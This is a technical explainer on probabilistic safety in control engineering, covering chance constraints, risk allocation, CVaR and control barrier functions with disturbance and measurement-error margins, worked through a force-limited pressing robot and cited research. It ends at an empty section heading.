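Boole's inequality holds however the violations depend on each other, but the dependence determines how much margin it wastes. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) analyze the possible cases in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*. If at most one violation can happen per run, the sum of the violation probabilities is exact. If violations are independent, very little margin is wasted, because the robot's true risk would be 0.995% instead of the permitted 1%. If a violation at one step always means a violation at every step, the true risk of the run is only 0.001%. A margin of 2.3 newtons would then have been enough, so the robot gives up 2 newtons unnecessarily.

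Ono and colleagues expect practical problems to lie near the favourable end, since hitting an obstacle at one time step does not usually mean hitting it at others. Frey, Steiner and How (2020) are more pessimistic in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, because a vehicle that strays into an obstacle often stays there for several time steps, and the sum counts the same collision at each of them.

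Both can be right, depending on how long an error lasts compared with a time step. If the pressing robot checks its force 1,000 times a second instead of 100, the same ten-second run has 10,000 steps and the margin rises from 4.3 to 4.8 newtons. When each disturbance lasts a tenth of a second, most of the extra readings repeat the previous one, so the larger margin guards against almost no new errors. With too few time steps, the sum misses violations that occur between them. Frey and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of *entering* the prohibited region during each interval, and their estimate becomes more accurate as the intervals shrink. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) also obtains tighter bounds than Boole's without assuming independence.

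### Dividing the risk unequally

*Risk allocation* means choosing each step's share of the total permitted risk to suit the task. Equal shares are rarely best. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who must keep the probability of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver keeps a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere.

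Suppose the pressing robot needs high force during only 100 of its 1,000 steps and presses with 80 newtons during the rest. At 80 newtons, the limit is 20 standard deviations away, so the risk is practically zero. The designer can divide the whole 1% among the 100 high-force steps, which gives each of them 0.01% and reduces their margin from 4.3 to 3.7 newtons.

An optimiser can find such a division. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, start with equal shares, compute the best controller for them and check how much of each share it uses. They take away part of the unused risk, give it to the constraints that limit the controller, and repeat. In their simulation, a spacecraft approaches another in 15 steps and may leave its permitted region with a probability of at most 3%. The true risk was 1.23% with equal shares and 2.998% with optimised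 shares.

Pilipovsky and Tsiotras count this as an improvement because the controller is less conservative. However, optimising the allocation in that example more than doubled the real risk, and they report only a slight fall in the objective value that the controller minimises. A designer who also cares about safety could reasonably prefer the equal shares.

Optimising margins before knowing the task can also allocate the risk to the wrong limit. Lorenzen and colleagues give an example with a lopsided error, a quantity that must stay between −1 and 1, and a permitted risk of 5%. Choosing the two margins together to maximise the permitted range allocates the whole 5% to the upper limit. If the task then pushes the quantity toward the lower limit, the controller must keep a full worst-case margin there.

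Marques Barbosa and Löfberg let the controller choose both the risk allocation and the strength of its feedback during operation. These choices interact because each margin is the standard deviation of the accumulated error, which depends on the feedback, multiplied by a normal quantile, which depends on the risk share. Such products are hard to optimise over, so the controller picks one of 125 feedback laws computed in advance and uses a conservative approximation of the quantile so that a standard solver can handle the remaining problem.

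They tested it on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target area with a total risk of at most 15%. With one obstacle, the fastest version averaged 0.35 seconds per decision, while solving a separate problem for each feedback law took 224 seconds. The timings come from a single simulated trip per case. If the model's time unit is one second, its steps last a tenth of a second, so even the fastest version would be too slow to run in real time. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg also did not address recursive feasibility.

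### Keeping a plan available

Recursive feasibility is harder to obtain with chance constraints than with worst-case margins. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 newton, ε = 1%, and feedback halves the error at each step, the planned force may reach 97.67 newtons one step ahead and 97.4 newtons two steps ahead. If the plan is at 97.4 newtons for the second step and the first step's error is +1 newton, half a newton of that error remains after feedback. The old plan now leads to 97.9 newtons, which is above the 97.67 allowed one step ahead. Any first error above 0.55 newtons has this effect, and such errors occur on 29% of steps, whereas worst-case margins leave room for them.

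The pressing robot can usually replan with less force, but a system with weaker actions may have no feasible plan. One earlier solution assumes the worst case for every error except the last. If the robot's errors cannot exceed 4 newtons, this raises the margin two steps ahead from 2.6 to 4.3 newtons, which removes much of the benefit of the chance constraint.

Lorenzen and colleagues keep the smaller margins and add one constraint on the first step of the plan. Whatever error occurs, the next state must lie in a set from which the controller can find a feasible plan at that step and every later one. This still requires a bound on the errors, but the bound affects only the first step. A tuning parameter sets the highest permitted probability that the previous plan becomes infeasible. Setting it to zero gives the cautious earlier solution, while larger values allow more starting states but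 can slow convergence to the target.

The method was tested on a model of a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage to another, with a permitted violation probability of 20%. An earlier method, which protects against every error in a chosen region, produced violations 14.4% of the time over the first six steps. In 10,000 simulations with the quantile margins, the violation rate reached the permitted 20%, and the controller achieved a lower value of the objective being minimized. In a second test with more constraints, the controller could find plans from a set of starting states 1.7 times as large as with the earlier method and 3.4 times as large as with worst-case MPC.

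Part of this advantage comes from the high permitted violation rate. At 20%, the one-step margin in this example is about 0.8 standard deviations, while the largest possible error is about 3.5. At 0.1%, the margin would be about 3 standard deviations, so the two methods would differ much less. Some later methods do not need a bound on the errors. *From Data to Predictive Control* (Balim, Carron and colleagues, 2024) proves recursive feasibility and chance-constraint satisfaction for normally distributed noise and a model estimated from data, provided the estimate of the model's uncertainty is valid.

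### The size of a violation

A chance constraint does not restrict how far the force can exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 newtons and the robot's ordinary errors stay within 1 newton, but the tool slips on 0.5% of steps and adds 20 newtons. A margin of 1 newton satisfies a 1% chance constraint, but a robot that plans for 99 newtons will reach 119 about once every 200 steps.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, takes the size of violations into account. For ε = 1%, it is the average force over the worst 1% of outcomes, and the constraint requires this average to be at most 100 newtons. A chance constraint applies the same limit only to the force at the edge of that worst 1%, which financial analysts call the *value at risk*.

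For normal errors the difference is small. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) gives the margin in this case as the standard deviation times the height of the standard normal curve at the quantile, divided by ε. For the pressing robot, the margins are 2.06, 2.67 and 3.37 newtons for ε of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. With the 1% margin, the force exceeds the limit on about 0.4% of steps, so a chance constraint with ε of about 0.4% would give the same margin.

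The difference is large for the slipping tool. Half of the worst 1% of errors are slips of 20 newtons and the other half are ordinary errors of about 1 newton, so the average is about 10.5 newtons. With that margin the robot plans for 89.5 newtons, and every slip still breaks the 100-newton limit by taking the force to 109.5. The average over the worst 1% of steps meets the limit because the ordinary errors in that group take the force to only about 90.5 newtons.

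*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) avoids this offsetting by averaging only the distance outside the safe set, which is zero when the system is inside. If the average excess over the worst 1% of steps may be at most 2 newtons, the slipping robot needs a margin of 16 newtons and its force peaks at 104 newtons. If that average must be zero, the constraint becomes a hard limit and the margin rises to 20 newtons. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2021) extends the idea to whole runs by taking the largest excess in each run and averaging it over the worst runs.

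CVaR is less useful if every violation has the same consequence. If the workpiece is a glass plate that shatters at 100 newtons, 101 newtons does as much damage as 130. *CC-VPSTO* (2024) shows that for such all-or-nothing failures, a CVaR constraint is equivalent to a chance constraint with a smaller permitted probability, so it is simpler to set that probability directly.

CVaR also does not remove the need to know the tail. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the margin that guarantees the CVaR constraint for every distribution with those values is the same as Cantelli's, 9.95 newtons for ε = 1%. A designer who uses Cantelli's margin therefore already satisfies the CVaR constraint.

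### Catastrophic failures

The hardest disagreement is over whether any positive ε is acceptable when a single violation could kill someone. Ono and colleagues argue that some risk is unavoidable, because there is usually some probability of a disturbance large enough to push a vehicle out of its safe region. In their example, the passengers of a small automated aircraft accept a 0.001% risk of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras use chance constraints because hard limits on the state are difficult to impose when noise is unbounded. Demanding zero risk can also leave a controller with no permitted action. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore allows a limited amount of risk at each step and penalises the controller for using it.

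One objection is that small risks add up. If a million flights each carry a 0.001% risk, about ten of them will enter a storm or a no-fly zone. A second is that an optimiser will use the risk it is permitted. The spacecraft controller's true risk rose from 1.23% to almost exactly 3% because the constraint allowed it, although the lower risk was achievable with nearly the same performance. A third is that a probability as small as 0.001% is hard to check. If the error's mean and standard deviation are right but its distribution is not normal, the 4.3-newton margin could allow violations on up to 5% of steps.

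These objections make a strong case against choosing a large ε for dangerous tasks, although zero risk is still unachievable because even a worst-case bound can be wrong. If the errors are normally distributed, reducing the permitted probability from 1% to one in a billion per step adds only 3.7 newtons to the margin, so the designer has little reason to accept the higher risk. If the tail is unknown, the designer can't justify promising one in a billion at any practical margin. It may then be better to change the machine, for example by fitting a motor too weak to press with more than 100 newtons.

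## Control barrier functions and the permitted speed of approach

The margins described so far limit how close to 100 newtons the robot may plan to go, but not how fast it gets there. With a 5-newton margin and a strong enough drive, the pressing robot may go from zero force to 95 newtons in a single step. A *control barrier function* limits the speed of approach instead, so the system has to slow down as it nears the limit.

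### The barrier condition

A *barrier function*, h, gives each state a number that is positive inside the permitted region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the pressing robot, the natural choice is h = 100 − F, the force remaining before the limit. The states where h is zero or more form the *safe set*. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as forward invariance of this set, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves.

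For a controller that acts in steps, the barrier condition is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h

where the *decay rate* γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. It is the largest fraction of h that the system may lose in one step.

If h starts at h₀ ≥ 0, it is at least (1 − γ)h₀ after one step and at least (1 − γ)^k h₀ after k steps. None of these bounds is negative, so h never becomes negative. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives much the same proof. The argument still works if γ changes from step to step, as long as it never exceeds 1. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes controllers that choose the decay rate together with the action, with a penalty for departing from a reference rate.

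With a perfect model, the condition for the pressing robot becomes u ≤ γ(100 − F). If γ = 0.2 and the force is 80 newtons, the robot may add at most 4 newtons, compared with 20 under the 100-newton limit alone. Starting from zero, it can reach at most 20 newtons after one step, 36 after two, 48.8 after three and 100(1 − 0.8^10), or about 89, after ten.

| Decay rate γ | Permitted rise at 80 N | Highest force after 10 steps from zero | Steps needed to reach 99 N |
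|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 2 N | 65.1 N | 44 |
| 0.2 | 4 N | 89.3 N | 21 |
| 0.5 | 10 N | 99.9 N | 7 |
| 1 | 20 N | 100 N | 1 |

A decay rate of 1 gives back the bare limit, because the condition then requires only that h(next) be at least zero.

### Speed of approach and distance from the limit

With a perfect model, the barrier condition lets the force get arbitrarily close to the 100-newton limit. With γ = 0.2, the force can come within 0.002 newtons of it after 50 steps. A fixed margin always keeps the planned force at or below 95 newtons, but it doesn't limit how fast the robot reaches that level.

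The margin and the barrier condition therefore protect against different errors. Suppose again that the surface is stiffer than the model assumes, so the robot gets 1.4 newtons for every newton it commands. With the 5-newton margin, a robot at zero force may command 95 newtons and get 133. With the barrier condition and γ = 0.2, it may command at most 20 and get 28. Its later commands shrink as it approaches the limit, so h falls by at most 28% per step instead of 20% and stays positive. The surface would have to be more than five times as stiff as the model assumes before the force passed 100 newtons.

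The barrier condition alone does not protect against random errors. At 99 newtons it permits a planned force of 99.2, and an error of 2 newtons then takes the force to 101.2, above the limit. A 5-newton margin would have absorbed that error. A designer who needs both to limit the speed of approach and to absorb random errors can subtract a margin inside the barrier condition.

### Continuous time and the shape of the speed limit

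Much of the theory treats time as continuous. If ḣ is the rate at which h changes, the condition is

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is an *extended class-K function*. This means that α is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero, and that it also has values for negative h. The permitted speed of approach therefore shrinks to zero at the edge. At the edge itself the condition requires ḣ ≥ 0, so h cannot fall any further.

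This last step relies on a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which requires h to have a nonzero slope at the edge. The function (100 − F)³ has the right signs but is flat at 100 newtons. Its rate of change there is zero no matter how fast the force is rising, so the condition would not stop a robot at exactly 100 newtons from pressing harder.

The simplest choice for α is a straight line, α(h) = λh, which guarantees that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−λt). Over a step of Δ seconds, h loses at most a fraction 1 − e^(−λΔ) of its value. A decay rate γ of 0.2 at 100 steps a second corresponds to λ of about 22 per second. At 1,000 steps a second, the same speed limit requires γ to be 0.022. An engineer who speeds up the controller but leaves γ at 0.2 will allow the force to approach its limit ten times as fast.

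A curved speed limit can be looser than a straight line far from the boundary and stricter near it. In MathWorks' documentation, *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions*, the typical form multiplies a power of h by a factor. A cubic curve that matches the straight line at h = 50 permits four times the line's speed at h = 100 and only 4% of it at h = 10.

In discrete time, the permitted decrease in h in one step must also be no larger than h. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) states this requirement for general curves. With a decay rate of 1.5, a robot at 80 newtons, where h is 20, could add 30 newtons in one step and exceed the limit. Continuous time needs no such cap because h must pass through zero before becoming negative.

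The values of α for negative h matter if an error has already pushed the system outside the safe set, because the condition then requires h to rise. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses how robust barrier conditions are to such perturbations. At 104 newtons, h is −4 and the step version of the condition requires h(next) ≥ −3.2, so the force must fall to 103.2 newtons or lower. A low decay rate slows the required return as well as the approach. With γ = 0.2, the force may still be 0.4 newtons over the limit ten steps later.

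### How the condition developed

Nagumo's theorem states that a set is forward invariant exactly when h does not fall anywhere on the set's edge. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) uses a similar idea to verify systems whose controllers already exist. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every starting state, and never increasing where it equals zero. No path can then lead from a starting state to an unsafe one, so engineers can prove safety without calculating every state the system could reach.

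Finding such a function is harder. The functions that meet these conditions do not form a convex set, so standard optimisation methods can't search that set directly. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore also gave a stricter, convex version, in which B never increases anywhere, but it rules out some valid certificates.

*Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions* (Wieland and Allgöwer, 2007) extended certificates to systems whose actions are still to be chosen. In the notation used here, its condition required some available action with ḣ ≥ 0. This is too strict for the pressing robot if the controller has to meet it at every state, because the force could then never rise, and a robot that starts at zero force could never press on anything.

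If the condition is imposed only at the edge, the robot may press harder at full speed until it reaches 100 newtons, and must then stop instantly. Control laws of this kind are discontinuous and can *chatter*, switching rapidly back and forth at the edge.

Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014), in *Control barrier function based quadratic programs with application to adaptive cruise control*, found a condition between these extremes. They used a function B that grows to infinity at the edge, such as 1/h, and let it increase at a rate of up to γ/B, where γ is a positive constant. B is small far from the edge, so the permitted increase is large there and shrinks near the edge. For B = 1/h, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ −γh³, so the permitted speed of approach is proportional to h³. Their cruise controller solved a single optimisation problem that always enforced this condition and relaxed the target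 speed when the two conflicted.

The version with h itself followed in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016). Values that grow without bound are awkward for real-time computation, whereas h goes to zero at the edge and remains defined beyond it. A special case, ḣ ≥ −h, had already appeared in viability theory, the study of which sets a controller can keep a system inside. Engineers have since applied the approach to many kinds of machine. Rauscher, Kimmel and Hirche, in *Constrained Robot Control Using Control Barrier Functions*, use it to enforce limits on a robot's joints, workspace, velocity and force.

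Ames, Xu and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a closed and bounded safe set is forward invariant, then some α exists for which h satisfies the barrier condition on that set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues therefore call the condition minimally restrictive. It is minimally restrictive in the sets it can protect, but a designer has to choose a particular α, which can forbid harmless actions. For example, with a perfect model, the pressing robot could safely go from 80 to 95 newtons in one step, but a decay rate of 0.2 forbids it.

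### Limits that respond late

The barrier condition can guide an action only if the action affects h. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, define the *relative degree* of h as the number of times one has to differentiate it before the action appears. In discrete time, it is the number of steps before an action affects h. The pressing robot has a relative degree of one. A limit on a robot's position usually has a relative degree of two, because motors change position only by first changing velocity.

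To see what momentum does, let v be the change in force per step, and let the action change v:

F(next) = F + v and v(next) = v + u

Now h(next) = 100 − F − v, whatever the robot chooses for u. By the time the controller acts, the barrier condition for the next step already holds or fails. A *high-order barrier* deals with this by adding a second function:

h₁ = h(next) − (1 − γ)h = γ(100 − F) − v

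This function is positive while the force rises more slowly than the barrier condition permits. The action does affect h₁ one step later, so the controller can impose a barrier condition on h₁ as well. With γ = 0.2 for both conditions, the result is

u ≤ 0.04(100 − F) − 0.4v

At 80 newtons with v = 3, the force is rising more slowly than the permitted 4 newtons per step, but the robot must already reduce v by at least 0.4. The earlier proof now applies twice, first to show that h₁ never becomes negative, so the original barrier condition always holds, and then to show that h never becomes negative. Systems with a higher relative degree need one more function for each extra step of delay.

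*High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only states that satisfy every condition in this chain. At 80 newtons with v = 5, the robot is below its force limit but h₁ is −1, so it is outside the protected set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing decay rates to suit the starting state. Here the first rate would have to be at least v/h = 0.25. The robot's drive would then need to be strong enough to reduce v by at least 1.25 at once. Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2022) object that adding functions changes the safe set in complicated ways. They propose constructing the barrier function by *backstepping*, which works through the layers of a system in turn.

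High-order barriers can handle limits that matter only at one moment. Ames, Coogan and colleagues simulated a two-legged robot that had to place each foot on a stepping stone. The foot's position matters only when it lands, but a barrier condition has to hold throughout the step. They therefore required the foot to stay inside one circle and outside another, with the circles placed so that every path between them ended on the stone.

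An action can also lose its effect at particular states. Suppose the robot with momentum must keep its force between 85 and 100 newtons, and the designer uses one smooth function that is zero at both ends and positive between them. The function must have a maximum somewhere in the range, where its slope is zero and the usual relative degree breaks down. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which every candidate function for keeping an output within a band fails for this reason. The robot can use two functions instead, 100 − F and F − 85. With γ = 0.2, their conditions always leave a range of 0.6 newtons for u, provided the drive can produce the required changes.

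### When a candidate qualifies

A function with the right signs is only a candidate control barrier function until the designer proves that, at every state in the safe set, some action within the machine's real limits satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour. Its distance from the wall is still positive, but stopping in time would take a deceleration of about 170 times gravity.

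Limits on the robot's actions can also rule out a decay rate. Suppose the robot with momentum can change v, measured in newtons per step, by at most 1 in each step. The high-order condition requires the strongest braking when the force is rising at the full permitted speed, v = γ(100 − F). At that speed it requires u ≤ −γ²(100 − F). With γ = 0.2 and a force of 50 newtons, v is 10 and the robot would have to reduce it by 2, which it can't do. This state is dangerous, because even under full braking the force rises by another 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 newtons and reaches 105, which is over the limit of 100. With γ = 0.1, the condition requires a reduction of at most 1 at any force between 0 and 100 newtons, so the high-order barrier is valid over that range.

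The 2014 cruise controller had the same difficulty. Its safety rule required a following distance D, in metres, of at least half the speed in kilometres per hour. This is 1.8 times the speed v in metres per second, so the natural candidate is h = D − 1.8v. In the simulation, the car's target speed was 24 metres per second, the car ahead travelled at 13.9, and comfort limited braking to 0.3 times gravity. At 24 metres per second, the required distance is 43.2 metres. A car exactly that far behind closes the gap at 10.1 metres per second, while braking at the comfort limit reduces the required distance by only 5.3 metres per second. Ignoring drag, h falls by at least 4.8 metres per second whatever the controller does. A simulated controller that used this candidate without a force limit kept its distance but braked harder than the comfort limit allowed.

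Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada then subtracted the distance the car would lose while slowing to the other car's speed v₀:

h = D − 1.8v − (v − v₀)²/(2a)

where a is the maximum deceleration. The required distance at 24 metres per second rises to 60.6 metres, and full braking at the edge now increases h. The simulated car respected its braking limit but began braking earlier and stayed farther back. Part of the extra distance was unnecessary, because the formula still demands the gap for 24 metres per second after the car has slowed down. Without drag, full braking would preserve the required gap from about 47 metres. The 2016 paper by Ames, Xu and colleagues derived both a simple conservative barrier and a more complicated one that permits every safe state when rolling resistance is ignored.

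This idea works for other systems too. Ames, Coogan and colleagues choose an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h as the system's smallest distance from the limit during that manoeuvre. For the pressing robot with momentum, this gives h = 100 − F − v(v + 1)/2 when v is a positive whole number. At 80 newtons with v = 5, the robot has 5 newtons to spare, although the high-order barrier with γ = 0.2 excluded that state. Under mild conditions, h is a valid control barrier function, because the manoeuvre itself always satisfies the barrier condition. However, a poor manoeuvre makes the safe set unnecessarily small. If h has no formula, the controller also has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate how a change in each state variable would affect h, which takes a lot of computation for systems with many variables.

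These examples have few enough variables that checking a candidate by hand is practical. Prajna and Jadbabaie warn that, in general, even proving that a given certificate meets its conditions is hard. For systems described by polynomials, they use software that searches for a way to write the relevant expressions as sums of squares, which can't be negative. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead tests the decay condition at a finite number of states and uses bounds on how quickly the system can change to cover the states in between. The number of tests can grow quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

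Proofs made separately for each barrier may also fail to cover a switch between barriers. Suppose the pressing robot works on steel with a limit of 100 newtons and then slides onto glass with a limit of 60. The first barrier lets it reach the glass at 95 newtons, where the second guarantee does not apply. Ahmad and Leahy (2026), in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads*, attribute the failures of phase-by-phase designs to these handovers and model each handover as an independent trial. They solve this by keeping all the controllers inside one set that satisfies every barrier, so the pressing robot would have to stay below 60 newtons on the steel as well.

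## Barrier margins for disturbances, sampling and measurement error

A persistent error can carry the pressing robot well past 100 newtons even if every command satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose the drive adds 2 newtons to every command, so that the error is always at its largest value, w̄ = 2, and the policy always asks for the largest change that the condition permits. The distance from the limit, h = 100 − F, then follows

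h(next) = (1 − γ)h − w̄

With γ = 0.2, a force that starts at 100 newtons rises to 102, 103.6 and 104.9 newtons over the next three steps. It approaches 110 newtons, where h = −w̄/γ = −10. There the condition requires a reduction of 2 newtons per step, and the error cancels that reduction.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) proves that if a system starts in the safe set, no sequence of errors up to w̄ takes h below −w̄/γ. Xu and colleagues likewise found that, in continuous time, a system under a small persistent disturbance stays in a slightly larger set, which grows with the disturbance. They treat disturbances that vanish at the edge of the safe set separately, because the original set then stays invariant. A surface that returns 1.4 newtons for every newton commanded causes this kind of error, since the command shrinks to zero at the limit and the error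 shrinks with it.

Errors that vary from step to step also cause violations. If they are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 newton, the force eventually fluctuates around the 100-newton limit with a standard deviation of 1.7 newtons and exceeds the limit about half the time.

### Adding a barrier margin

To correct for the error, the designer subtracts a barrier margin c from the predicted value of h:

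h(predicted) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h

The error can make the real h at most w̄ smaller than predicted. With c = w̄, the real h therefore satisfies the original condition, so the proof that it never becomes negative applies again. If the drive adds 2 newtons to every command, the force now approaches exactly 100 newtons.

For the pressing robot, the new condition is u ≤ γ(100 − F) − c, which is the same as

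u ≤ γ(100 − c/γ − F)

This is the ordinary barrier condition for a limit of 100 − c/γ, or 90 newtons. Without error, the force stops rising there, 10 newtons short of the real limit.

| Decay rate γ | Highest force with no margin and a constant error of 2 N | Final force with c = 2 N and no error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 102 N | 98 N |
| 0.5 | 104 N | 96 N |
| 0.2 | 110 N | 90 N |
| 0.1 | 120 N | 80 N |
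| 0.05 | 140 N | 60 N |

A smaller decay rate is therefore not always safer. It slows the approach to the limit, but it also slows the return after an error pushes the force too high, so errors accumulate for longer. For the same reason, the tubes in robust predictive control widen when feedback is weak.

Most of the 10-newton gap comes from requiring a gradual approach even under the worst error. The pressing robot could instead follow two rules, u ≤ 0.2(100 − F) and F + u ≤ 98. It would still approach slowly, and no error of up to 2 newtons could push the force past the limit. Without errors, it could work at 98 newtons instead of 90. This works because the robot can undo a 2-newton error in one step. A robot with momentum may need several steps, and a cap on the next planned force would then come too late.

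### Input-to-state safety

*Input-to-state safety* means that a bounded disturbance can push a system only a bounded distance outside its safe set, and that this distance shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. According to *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023), Romdlony and Jayawardhana developed the concept from an older theory of how disturbances affect stability. Kolathaya and Ames adapted it to barrier functions in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018). Engineers already left a buffer for disturbances, but Kolathaya and Ames knew of no method for estimating its size.

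They give a small example of a system that is safe without disturbances but unsafe with one. A quantity x must stay at or below 2 and changes at the rate −x + x²u. With u = 0, x falls toward zero. If a disturbance adds 1 to the action, however, the rate at x = 2 becomes +2 and increases as x grows. Starting from 2, x then reaches infinity in about 0.7 time units.

The disturbance does so much damage because the system multiplies it by x². The remedy is a margin that grows with this multiplier. Let a be the effect of one unit of action on the rate of change of h, and let κ be a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition becomes

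ḣ ≥ −λh + a²/κ

where ḣ is the rate predicted without the disturbance. A disturbance of size w̄ can lower the real rate by at most |a|w̄. The margin makes up for this except for a shortfall of at most κw̄²/4, because a²/κ − |a|w̄ + κw̄²/4 is a perfect square and so cannot be negative. The system therefore never goes further than κw̄²/(4λ) past its limit. In the example, a controller of this kind uses u = −x², and the formula guarantees that x stays at or below 2.25 under the same disturbance.

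A smaller κ reduces the possible overshoot but keeps the system further from the limit in ordinary operation. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lets κ grow with h, so the margin is large near the limit and shrinks with distance from it. For the pressing robot, c could be 2e^(−0.4h) newtons instead of a constant 2. Without errors, the force then stops at 97 newtons instead of 90, and even in the worst case it does not exceed 100. If the margin shrinks any faster, an error of 2 newtons can push the force slightly over the limit.

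Alan and colleagues simulated a truck following a vehicle that braked from 15 metres per second to a stop. Their controller used a simple model, while the simulator included the engine, gearbox, tyres and brakes. Without a margin, the truck avoided a crash but left its safe set. It also left the set with a small constant margin. A larger constant margin kept it inside, but the truck then kept a long gap even at constant speed, which would encourage other drivers to cut in. The tunable margin kept the truck in the safe set without the long gap. The simulation covered a single braking manoeuvre, and the theorem guarantees only that the truck stays in a slightly larger set.

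The tunable margin can also require more than the machine can deliver. When both vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second at the edge of the safe set, the formula for the truck adds about 230 metres per second squared of braking, far above the truck's assumed maximum of 6. The truck never got that close to the edge in the simulation, but a larger disturbance could have pushed it there.

Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, calculate how large the margin can be while some permitted action still satisfies the condition. If the pressing robot can reduce its force by at most b newtons per step, the margin c must not exceed γh + b. With b = 1 and γ = 0.2, a 2-newton margin means that no permitted action satisfies the condition once the force is above 95 newtons. Reducing the margin would make the condition feasible again, but the force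 could still pass 100 newtons, because a persistent 2-newton error exceeds the 1-newton correction available at each step. Li and colleagues choose the margin's parameters before operation by checking a finite sample of states dense enough to cover the whole safe set.

### Robust barrier functions

Input-to-state safety tolerates small violations. A *robust control barrier function* instead requires, at every state in the safe set, a single permitted action that satisfies the barrier condition under every possible disturbance. Jankovic used the name in *Robust control barrier functions for constrained stabilization of nonlinear systems* (2018). The controller cannot check every disturbance separately, so it subtracts the largest loss any of them can cause. For the pressing robot this loss is w̄, so the method again gives c = w̄. For more complicated systems, *Advances in the Theory of Control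 Barrier Functions* (2023) bounds the loss by multiplying the largest disturbance by the steepest slope of h.

In *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026) prefer this approach when even small violations are unacceptable, but acknowledge that input-to-state safety is usually less conservative. Input-to-state safety can also avoid violations, because, as Alan and colleagues point out, a designer can start from a smaller safe set so that the enlarged set still fits inside the original one.

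Finding a robust barrier function is harder than using one. Freire and colleagues construct one from a controller that already brings the system to a chosen target. Their *robust dynamic safety margin* is the system's smallest distance from the limit on the way to the target, under the worst disturbances, if the target stayed fixed.

Suppose the pressing robot moves halfway to its target at each step, which limits its deviation to 4 newtons, as in the tube example. The dynamic safety margin is then 4 newtons when the force and target are both at 92 newtons, and zero when both are at 96. While the target is fixed, the margin cannot fall, because it already allows for every later error. The controller can therefore always stay safe by keeping the target fixed and continuing to move toward it. Freire and colleagues use this argument to prove that the margin is a robust control barrier function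 for the system and its target together. The guarantee depends on correct bounds for the disturbance and for how quickly the controller removes deviations.

### Sampling and measurement error

If the force can rise by at most 50 newtons per second and the controller checks it 20 times a second, the force can rise by at most 50/20 = 2.5 newtons between readings. Keeping every reading at or below 97.5 newtons therefore keeps the force at or below 100 newtons between readings. If each reading is 20 milliseconds old, the force may have risen by up to another newton. Kolathaya and Ames cite work on flying robots in which delays in sensing and actuation led to collisions, even though the controllers used barrier functions to keep the robots apart.

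A smaller margin is enough if the barrier condition guarantees that the next reading is within its limit, because any peak before then must come back down in time. If the force also cannot fall faster than 50 newtons per second, the highest possible peak is halfway between the readings and exceeds them by 1.25 newtons.

Measurement error affects the barrier condition differently from a disturbance. Suppose the sensor can be wrong by up to e newtons. If it reads too low, the robot overestimates h by e, and the condition permits a command that is too large by γe. The barrier margin therefore has to be

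c = w̄ + γe

With w̄ = 2, e = 1 and γ = 0.2, c is 2.2 newtons, so the force stops c/γ = 11 newtons below the limit when there are no errors. Disturbances account for 10 of those newtons because they change the force itself, and a new one can arrive at every step before the robot has corrected the last. Sensor error accounts for only 1 because it does not change the force itself.

*Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions* (2020) extends input-to-state safety to measurement errors, allowing the system to leave its safe set by an amount that depends on the error's size. To prevent this, a designer can shrink the safe set by the largest change in h that a measurement error can cause. If the pressing robot's sensor can be off by up to 1 newton, its limit becomes 99 newtons.

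### When margins add up

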